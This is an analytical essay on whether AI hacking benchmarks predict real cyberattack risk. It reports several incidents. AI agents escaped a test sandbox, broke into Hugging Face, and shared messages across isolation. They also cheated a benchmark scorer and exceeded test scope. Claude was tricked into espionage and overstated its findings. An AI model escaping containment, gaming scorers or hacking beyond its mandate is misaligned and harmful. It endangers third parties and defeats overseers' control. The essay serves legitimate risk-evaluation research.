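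No one would have predicted such a complete reversal on Zero Energy, even from the results on FrontierCyber as a whole. Across FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times Sol's. Suppose the same ratio held on Zero Energy and Sol also had 12 attempts. If Sol's chance of success on each attempt was one in three, Astra's would have been about 63%. The chance that Sol would then fail 12 times and Astra succeed 11 times is about 1 in 19,000, and assuming a different chance for Sol doesn't make that result much more likely.

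This calculation wrongly treats Zero Energy as a typical FrontierCyber challenge. Zero Energy has many steps, so a modest gain in skill could produce a larger gain in success rate, and its runs were long enough for a persistent model to recover from mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. If Sol misunderstood the network in the same way every time, 12 failures would be much less surprising. FrontierCyber showed that Astra was clearly better, but predicting how much better it would be on Zero Energy required a more similar test.

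The most direct warning came from testing Astra. Before its August notice about Astra, OpenAI had rated Sol only High for hacking. Days after the notice, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of Sol while preparing companies for autonomous attacks. This gave defenders some time, but OpenAI could give the warning only because it had already built the more capable model.

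### Steady trends and short-lived ceilings

The case for relying on trends is strongest for averages over many tasks. The software forecast for 2026 was close, and the doubling times for hacking and software both imply that horizons are growing several-fold each year. If that continues, failure on a task far above a model's horizon gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. Progress to mastering 55-hour tasks should take longer from a one-hour horizon than from a ten-hour one, even if nobody can give exact dates.

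The hacking record gives less support for predicting precise dates. Models beat the hard challenges and Zero Energy sooner than a steady trend or the testers had implied, and two models got ahead of AISI's trend. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. Because these forecasts all erred on the late side, a date projected from the hacking trend is probably better treated as a late estimate than as a central one.

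This evidence has a selection problem, because a range that models suddenly solve attracts more attention than one they keep failing. GPT-6 Astra still solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, and its score for avoiding detection was almost the same as Sol's. A skill that has barely changed between two models may limit real attacks even when other skills improve sharply, although two models are too few to show that it has stopped improving.

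AI may also be speeding up the research that produces better models, in which case older trends would underestimate future progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that general capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would cut the 27-month wait in the invented ladder to about 14 months, and the full range would put it between 9 and 21 months.

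This estimate is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is also about general ability, and progress in hacking could speed up by more or less than that.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure grew between June and October.

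Naam's objection is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. It applies less to hacking tasks in which a model can easily check whether it has succeeded, a check that research work often lacks. Zero Energy also had no prepared solution and took the models many hours, yet they solved it sooner than AISI had expected. The objection applies more to the parts of an attack that Zero Energy left out, such as staying hidden from a security team that changes its defences.

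How soon other developers will catch up may be easier to forecast than when the leading model will first succeed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders by four to six months. The same lag after GPT-6 Astra's release would put a comparable open model in early 2027. The NCSC gives a wider window, expecting open models to reach similar hacking skill sometime in 2027. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards, so a test with the safeguards off is closer to how attackers would use it.

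## Check the ladder against real attacks

Forecasting when models will solve the hardest tasks is useful only if the models that solve them are also better at real attacks. Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the test, as when students with higher college admissions scores later get better grades. A difficulty ladder has predictive validity if a model's results on its tasks predict how often the model could break into real systems.

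### Built tasks and real products

GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard self-contained challenges at least once. In the same assessment, it solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, where the targets are real products. A model can therefore solve the hardest purpose-built challenges on a ladder and still fail most of those against real products. One likely reason is that a purpose-built challenge always contains an exploitable flaw, whereas a current product may have none that anyone could find in the time allowed.

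On the larger set of real-product challenges that Irregular used later, Sol's success rate was also almost the same across the predicted Easy, Medium and Hard rungs. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before the runs, then adjusts the estimate using the solutions and partial progress that models achieve. The adjusted ladder should fit the tested models better, but only the original estimates can show whether Irregular can predict difficulty.

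Even a test on real products can differ from normal use. GPT-6 Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such attacks. Astra would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox in an ordinary installation.

Real targets also change from day to day. In one FrontierCyber run, Sol noticed a bug fix that developers had added to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the run began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, and Sol completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release with the fix. If the run had started two hours earlier, the fix would not have been in the public code at the start.

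### Which way each difference pushes the result

A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if the test is easier than a real attack, because the model failed despite the advantage, and less reassuring if the test is harder.

| In a typical test | In a real attack | Effect on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The designer has planted a weakness | There may be no usable weakness, or several | Usually more reassuring |
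| Nobody defends the network | A security team may respond | More reassuring |
| Noisy actions cost nothing | Noise may expose the attacker | More reassuring |
| The goal is clear and easy to check | The attacker has to work out what is worth taking | More reassuring |
| The tester chooses the target | The attacker may choose the weakest | Less reassuring |
| Time and tokens run out | The attacker may keep trying for months | Less reassuring |
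| The model has a fixed set of tools | The attacker can add tools, stolen passwords or human help | Less reassuring |

Nobody has measured how large most of these effects are, so a tester can't assume that they cancel out.

Some differences between tests and real attacks are hard to remove safely. In July 2026, AISI gave models live internet access during a test on its cyber ranges so they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI then found 19 cases of models going beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving Sol. Developers are responding to such incidents by isolating their tests more strictly, which makes the tests safer but less like real attacks. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce real conditions, and shouldn't try to after recent containment failures.

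### The weakest of many targets

The item response scale shows how much being free to choose a target can matter. Suppose the difficulty of organisations follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model has an ability of 0.

| Organisations to choose from | Expected difficulty of the weakest | Model's chance against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 16% |
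| 100 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 1,000 | −0.9 | 70% |

If a tester ran this model ten times against an average organisation, all ten attempts would fail 83% of the time. But an attacker who could pick the weakest of 1,000 organisations would probably succeed on the first attempt.

This assumes the attacker can tell which organisation is weakest. An attacker who can't tell could still try 100 organisations once each and expect to break into four or five. The chance of success averages about 4.4% across all organisations, more than double the chance against an average organisation, because the few weak ones raise the average.

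In July 2026, a model accidentally attacked a real website that no tester had chosen as a target. Irregular was running capture-the-flag tests that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The fictional target in one test had the same name as the website. OpenAI reports that the model mistook the site for part of the test and broke in, apparently through a basic weakness. One site can't show how common such weaknesses are, but a model doesn't need expert-level skill to break into a site like that.

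### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know which AI model was responsible.

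Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal hacking test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said the incident implied that the abilities AISI had found when testing models such as Sol on simulated networks also applied in real-world settings.

OpenAI's August 26 technical report shows that the other model did most of the hacking. So although Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the attack is not good evidence that a model which fails the hardest test can still hack a major company.

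| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agents in the attack, according to METR | About 95% | About 5% |
| Getting out of the test environment | Found a way around the network controls to the internet | Not reported as finding the way out |
| Inside Hugging Face | Carried out the main attack and gained administrator-level access | Repeated an attack another agent had found, ran code on one server and copied some private data |
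| Attempts to go further | Reached several groups of servers, cloud accounts and private code | Hugging Face's systems denied wider access |

One Sol agent also checked that exposed user credentials worked, and it created a new repository on the platform. Another read ten protected rows of data using a credential from the agents' shared message board.

The incident is therefore good evidence that Sol could use a supplied attack on a live production system, but it doesn't show that Sol could have found the attack or taken over the network alone. Sol's failure at Zero Energy is consistent with this, because that range required a model to find its own way in. The incident is still a reason not to rely on such a failure, since an attacker could get the missing part from another model, a colleague or a published exploit.

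The agents also worked together, unlike in an ordinary test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack; if 5% of those were Sol agents, that would be about 35. The attack grew out of joint projects to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR thinks that similarly capable agents working alone probably could not have reached some of those projects' milestones, even over long runs. A test that gives each agent its own isolated environment would miss any gain from collaboration.

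The agents were working on ExploitGym, and their failures on it helped cause the attack. OpenAI counted 898 tasks in the benchmark at the time, and none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks were breaking into a real company, but a tester who looked only at the zero scores would have seen models at the limit of their ability.

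Successes on ExploitGym may be unreliable too. The benchmark's creators estimate, according to METR, that the intended flaw is impossible to exploit in 30 to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269. But only 198 tasks had never been solved, so either the estimate is too high or some tasks were solved by an unintended route. Some of those solutions could have come from cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents in the incident had already obtained the right flag by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a model had obtained it.

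Noise endangers an attacker only if someone notices it and acts, and in this case no one stopped the agents in time. On June 27, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but said there was no need to stop it. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later and went on through a weekend. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

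Several important facts remain unclear:

- **The research model's place on the ladder.** OpenAI's accounts give no scores for this model on AISI's ranges. OpenAI has shut the model down, and METR could not run it. The clearest real-world success therefore can't be compared with a test result. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents, so those traits may have mattered more than size.
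- **What Sol could have done alone.** The agents shared discoveries, so Sol's record in the attack isn't a measure of its independent skill.
- **How often attacks failed.** OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attempts but doesn't count them. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate against real systems.
- **How complete the record is.** METR did not check OpenAI's technical report or assess the extent of the break-in. It also relied heavily on Sol agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and expects that they made errors it did not catch.

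### A real weakness in AISI's cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more controlled test on a real system. Over two weeks, AISI staff had several models search for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

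One model found a way to do this by chaining five separate steps. It used less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The weakness was real, and AISI had not known about it. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A model that always got stuck halfway through the 32 steps of The Last Ones would score zero for complete takeovers, yet might manage a real attack of five steps. The five-step attack isn't necessarily easier, because steps can differ greatly in difficulty. But a designer who makes the top rung hard by adding steps may be testing the ability to complete a long series of steps, which many real attacks don't require.

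In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An attacker might therefore have gone unnoticed at an organisation with only the basic system. AISI doesn't report whether the advanced system's alerts would have come early enough to stop the attack.

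The models were much less reliable when AISI asked them only to read the source code and report problems. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported issues were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit in practice. A study of real systems should therefore count attacks that worked, not weaknesses that a model reports.

The result comes from one platform, and the attacker already had an insider's access. AISI doesn't name the model that found the route or report how many attempts each model made, so we can't tell how well a score on AISI's ladder predicts success on its cloud.

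### Whether tests overstate the danger

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives the main argument that capability tests exaggerate the risk. The paper points out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. It doesn't measure whether attackers would choose to use the model or how much damage would follow.

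The main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models can write convincing scam emails with little effort. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sharp fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If that explanation is right, the supply of cheap web addresses limited attacks more than the time it took to write emails, and a test of email writing would have measured a skill that attackers already had enough of.

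The same test might also have given high scores to the wrong emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply to them. By that reasoning, a fluent email is not necessarily more useful to a scammer.

They also cite research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a recognition system. One founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of a criminal using the most-studied kind to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

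These examples show that a high score doesn't necessarily lead to harm. They give much less support to the claim that a model is safe if it fails the hardest tasks, because attackers who prefer simple methods may never need the skills those tasks test. The phishing figures are also from 2023, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption might be slow. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose the target themselves while trying to pass a test, so an estimate based on what criminals choose to adopt would have left out this route to harm.

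Some testers complain that the tests reveal too little about the danger, not that they exaggerate it. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that testers measure perhaps "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and he now considers those benchmarks useless. Slater has a commercial interest in this view because Armadin sells tests that use AI agents to attack its customers' systems. But Irregular's results also show a large gap between tasks built for testing and real products.

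### From a benchmark score to an attack probability

Quantitative risk models try to supply the parts of risk that a benchmark leaves out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for a different kind of attack. Every model uses the same basic formula:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

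They first estimated these numbers for attackers without AI, using security reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers used AI with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. A computer simulation drew many values from the estimators' ranges and combined them into a range for the total harm.

Modest increases can together cause a large rise in harm because the formula multiplies them. In an invented example, 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success, for a total of $5 million. If AI raises these figures to 120 criminals, 15 attempts, 8% and $120,000, the total rises to about $17 million, roughly 3.5 times as much, although no single figure has doubled.

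To use a Cybench score, someone has to decide which tasks the model can do. Murray and colleagues treat Cybench as a Guttman scale, assuming that a model scoring 48% solves the easiest 48% of the tasks. An expert can then judge how much a model with skills up to that level would help an attacker.

A simple calculation shows how wrong this assumption could be. Suppose Cybench's 40 tasks range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and that making a task ten times as long cuts the odds of success to a tenth. A model that scores 48% would then solve about 15 of the easiest 19 tasks and about four of the other 21. It would also have about a one in three chance of solving at least one task longer than eight hours, although the assumption puts its limit at about 48 minutes.

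Making the assumption therefore means crediting the model with about four easy tasks that it can't do and missing about four harder ones that it can. The risk estimate will tend to be too high for attacks that need many routine skills and too low for attacks that need only one difficult breakthrough.

The Cybench results from 2024 support only half of the assumption. The sharp limit at 11 minutes fits it, although the 15-turn restriction may partly explain that limit. But all eight models also failed 27% of the tasks up to that limit, which doesn't fit.

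The next step, estimating a real attack's chance of success from a set of solved tasks, relies on judgement. Nine security experts made these estimates for one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues used AI models prompted to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The human experts' estimates of the damage and the numbers of attackers and attempts varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Their estimates of AI's effect also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the hardest tasks.

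Small errors in the probabilities also compound. If an attack has six independent steps, each with a 65% chance of success, estimating 70% per step raises the estimate for the whole attack from 7.5% to 12%. If the same misreading of a benchmark score causes the error at every step, the errors will all be in the same direction and won't cancel out.

Benchmark scores also can't distinguish between models that solve every task. Two models that scored 100% would get the same risk estimate, even if only one could take over a hardened network.

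In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI available at the time than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is a reasonable use for estimates based on so little data.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that scarce data on harm from AI makes such models hard to validate. They suggest reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change. This check could expose a large error, but other changes can hide a real effect. For example, the fall in phishing after a free service closed could have masked an increase caused by AI.

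### What a validation study would need

A proper study would run the same models, with the same scaffolds and budgets, on a difficulty ladder and on a sample of real systems. The researchers would record the ladder results and publish their predictions before testing the models on the real systems. Otherwise, they could adjust the difficulty labels until the two sets of results agreed.

They would have to choose the real systems at random from a defined group, such as hospitals or small manufacturers, and get each owner's permission. Owners who agree may have better security than those who refuse, so they should compare the two groups where they can. If attacking a live system would be too dangerous, they could attack a faithful copy like AISI's instead, with a security team watching and responding.

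The study would also need many models. GPT-6 Astra ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests on both built tasks and real products, but two unrelated rankings of two models would agree half the time by chance. The models should include several that fail the top rung, because safety claims are about those models.

The analysis could then test whether failure at the top adds anything to the rest of the ladder:

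log-odds of a real break-in = a + b × ability + c × top-rung success

Ability is estimated from the lower rungs, and top-rung success is 1 if the model solved any of the hardest tasks and 0 if it solved none. The study would estimate a, b and c from the results. If b is large and c is close to zero, the ladder predicts real attacks, but the hardest tasks add nothing beyond the easier ones. If c is large, failing all of the hardest tasks adds information that the easier tasks don't provide.

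The most useful number would be how often models that fail the top rung still break into real systems. To show with 95% confidence that such a model succeeds against fewer than 5% of the organisations in a group, researchers would need to test it against 59 of them chosen at random and see it fail every time. They would also have to report every failed attempt, how much help the model had at the start, and whether the defenders noticed in time to stop it.

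FrontierCyber comes closest to this. It has real products, difficulty predictions made in advance and results for more than one model, but its targets are individual products, not working organisations with staff to defend them. AISI's exercise had only one target, a realistic copy of a working platform. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose 2025 study Murray and colleagues describe, started from real attacks instead. They used more than 12,000 incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks. They then had experts identify the steps that took at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. Their approach can help a designer choose tasks that matter to attackers, but it doesn't measure whether a model that fails those tasks would also fail against a real target.

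## Ask whether success on the easier tasks is already dangerous

A ceiling failure shows that a model can't do the hardest tasks alone from start to finish, but many attackers don't need it to. A person can do the steps that the model can't, and a criminal who is content with easy victims may never face the hard steps. A model can also greatly reduce the time or money that one part of an attack takes, so that the same people can carry out more attacks. The model's success on easier tasks may therefore already be dangerous.

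### DeepMind's cost framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main risk from AI in hacking is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks, much as economists choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. The attacks should be common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.
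2. Divide each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, such as stealing data. Then find the bottlenecks, which are the stages where attackers struggle most. The cost of a stage includes the time, labour and knowledge it takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.
3. Write tests for the bottlenecks. These should measure how much faster and more reliable the stage becomes with the model, how much skill the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the stage on many targets.
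4. Run the tests and combine the results into one score for the fall in cost, with more weight on common or critical attacks.

The bottleneck depends on the attack. It may be finding a previously unknown flaw, which can take experts months, or, for a phishing gang, researching victims and getting a malicious file or link to them.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 new challenges, allowing 30 commands per attempt. The model solved both warm-up challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (Their list of solved challenges does include one hard one, with a 10% success rate, so the zero may be a mistake.)

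The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and 30% of those on writing malware, but only 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Avoiding detection usually took fewer commands, which may explain the high score. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not significantly assist a high-impact attack, but that AI was already helping attackers work faster and at larger scale. They also warned that testers had paid too little attention to stealth.

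Their trial didn't quantify the fall in cost. They show the potential savings in a colour-coded chart without figures, and the challenges measured whether the model could find a flag on its own, not how many hours it saved a person. A model that solves 40% of the stealth challenges could be very useful to attackers who usually get caught, but of little use to those who already avoid detection easily. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also long out of date, so the trial's method is now more useful than its scores.

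### Two models and one attack

A model's test score can be a poor guide to how much money it saves attackers. In an invented example, an attack has ten stages and costs an experienced gang $10,000. Nine stages are routine and cost $500 each. The remaining stage, finding an unknown flaw in the target's software, costs $5,500. A newcomer can do the routine stages at the same cost with published tools, but can't find the flaw or buy one.

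Neither model would complete the attack alone. Model A can find the flaw for $500 but fails all nine routine stages, while Model B can do them at almost no cost but can't find the flaw.

| | Stages the model can do | Gang's cost per attack | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | $10,000 | Can't attack |
| Model A | 1 of 10 | $5,000 | Can attack for $5,000 |
| Model B | 9 of 10 | $5,500 | Can't attack |

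A test that gave equal marks for each stage would score Model A at 10% and Model B at 90%. Yet Model A halves the gang's costs, so a gang with $100,000 could pay for 20 attacks instead of 10. It also enables the newcomer to carry out an attack. Model B doesn't help the newcomer, who still can't find the flaw, but it saves the gang almost as much as Model A does. A tester therefore has to specify the attacker before calling a stage a bottleneck.

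The saving from improving one stage follows a simple formula:

new cost = old cost × (1 − stage's share of the cost × share of that stage's cost removed)

For Model A, finding flaws accounts for 55% of the attack's cost, and the model cuts that part by 91%, so the whole attack costs about half as much as before. Even if the model found flaws for free, the attack would still cost 45% as much as before.

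Money doesn't always limit the number of attacks. If the gang can launder the proceeds of only ten thefts a year, either model would raise its profits without leading to more thefts.

A model can also save money at a stage where it nearly always fails. Suppose each attempt to find the flaw costs $50, and the gang does the work itself if the model fails. Since a success saves $5,500, an attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above about 0.9%. But if the model may falsely report success, and someone has to spend $500 checking each result, the chance has to be above 10%. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would be worth using in the first case but not in the second.

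### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example of people and a model sharing the work of an attack. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic says had Chinese state backing used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

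The group's members chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. They also told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in to approve the main decisions: when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

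Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

These figures measure how much of the work each side did, not how hard it was. Approving an attack requires no skill that the model lacks, so the operators could perhaps have let Claude continue without them. But Claude's results needed checking, because it often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The few minutes of human work may therefore have covered the stage where the model was weakest.

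Most of the tools were standard and publicly available, so many of the individual steps would probably be of medium difficulty on a ladder of hacking tasks. A whole intrusion is more like a cyber range. No model had yet finished the range called The Last Ones, so the model in this campaign would have failed the top task on a ladder that ended with that range. The real targets may have been easier than the range, but people were using the model to break into them.

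### Easy attacks at scale

A less skilled attacker can do well by sticking to easier tasks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group with low-to-medium technical skill. In under six weeks in early 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. The attacker looked for login pages that companies had left open to the internet and tried common passwords, which required no software flaw in the devices.

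Commercial AI models wrote much of the attacker's software and produced step-by-step attack plans. The attacker mostly failed at anything harder. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed security updates or closed the connections the attacks needed. When an exploit didn't work, the attacker couldn't fix it and moved on to easier targets.

This person, working with AI, also failed at the hardest tasks, yet took the complete set of login credentials from several organisations. AWS believes an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

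### Later misuse of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists two of them alongside the earlier cases. The last column is only a rough estimate because nobody has rerun these operations as tests.

| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Likely place on a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
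| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the scanning, break-ins and data analysis | Chose targets, approved main decisions, checked results | Many linked steps of medium difficulty |
| FortiGate break-ins, 2026 | Wrote tools and attack plans | Ran the attacks and gave up on hard targets | Lowest level, repeated hundreds of times |
| Lone French-speaking activist, 2026 | Built tools, reviewed code, helped exploit an undocumented flaw | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Mostly low to medium, with one harder step |
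| Chinese-speaking group that included two students, 2026 | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Built the workflows and took part in break-ins | High for finding flaws |

The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One of the Chinese-speaking group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month, though some may not have been real.

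Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The attackers it identified used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable's stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Either way, attackers did serious damage without the models that score highest on the hardest tests.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic also reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A test of what the model could do alone would give little warning of those attacks.

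The bottleneck can also change as models improve, so an analysis based on an earlier model may be wrong for the next one. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda could treat infrastructure and expertise as limits on phishing. Anthropic's later report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to register web addresses, set up servers and send phishing emails. AI also rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it.

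### What banned accounts used AI for

Individual cases can be unusual, so it helps to look at a larger group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in.

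Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's high score to the software that let Claude link the stages together.

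This evidence partly supports testers' focus on complete attacks, because linking the stages seems to matter more than the number of separate skills. But the attackers built much of what linked the stages. A model that loses track of a long attack with a tester's scaffold might keep going with an attacker's.

The risk scores should be interpreted cautiously. They include Anthropic's own assessment of how much the model contributed, so using Claude inside a live network may raise the score almost by definition. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and their sample excludes attackers who avoided detection.

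### The biology trial

None of these cases shows what the attackers would have achieved without AI. A randomised trial can show how much a model helps, because it compares similar people with and without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites.

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI but none in laboratory technique.

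Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants worked alone and could retry as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, compared with five of the 76 without it. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences Hong and colleagues published.

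| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

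None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test for a benefit from AI, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks in the table into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. An analysis that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that AI had helped at between 81 and 96%, depending on the task. Another analysis, which they chose after seeing the results, combined all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74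 to 2.62.

The main measure had the same weakness as the hardest tasks, because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one.

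### Why written scores looked better

By mid-2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial based on results from such tests. Those scores would have been a poor predictor of how many novices could finish the work.

In the DNA task, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. An expert who asks precise questions and rejects bad answers could get more from the same models.

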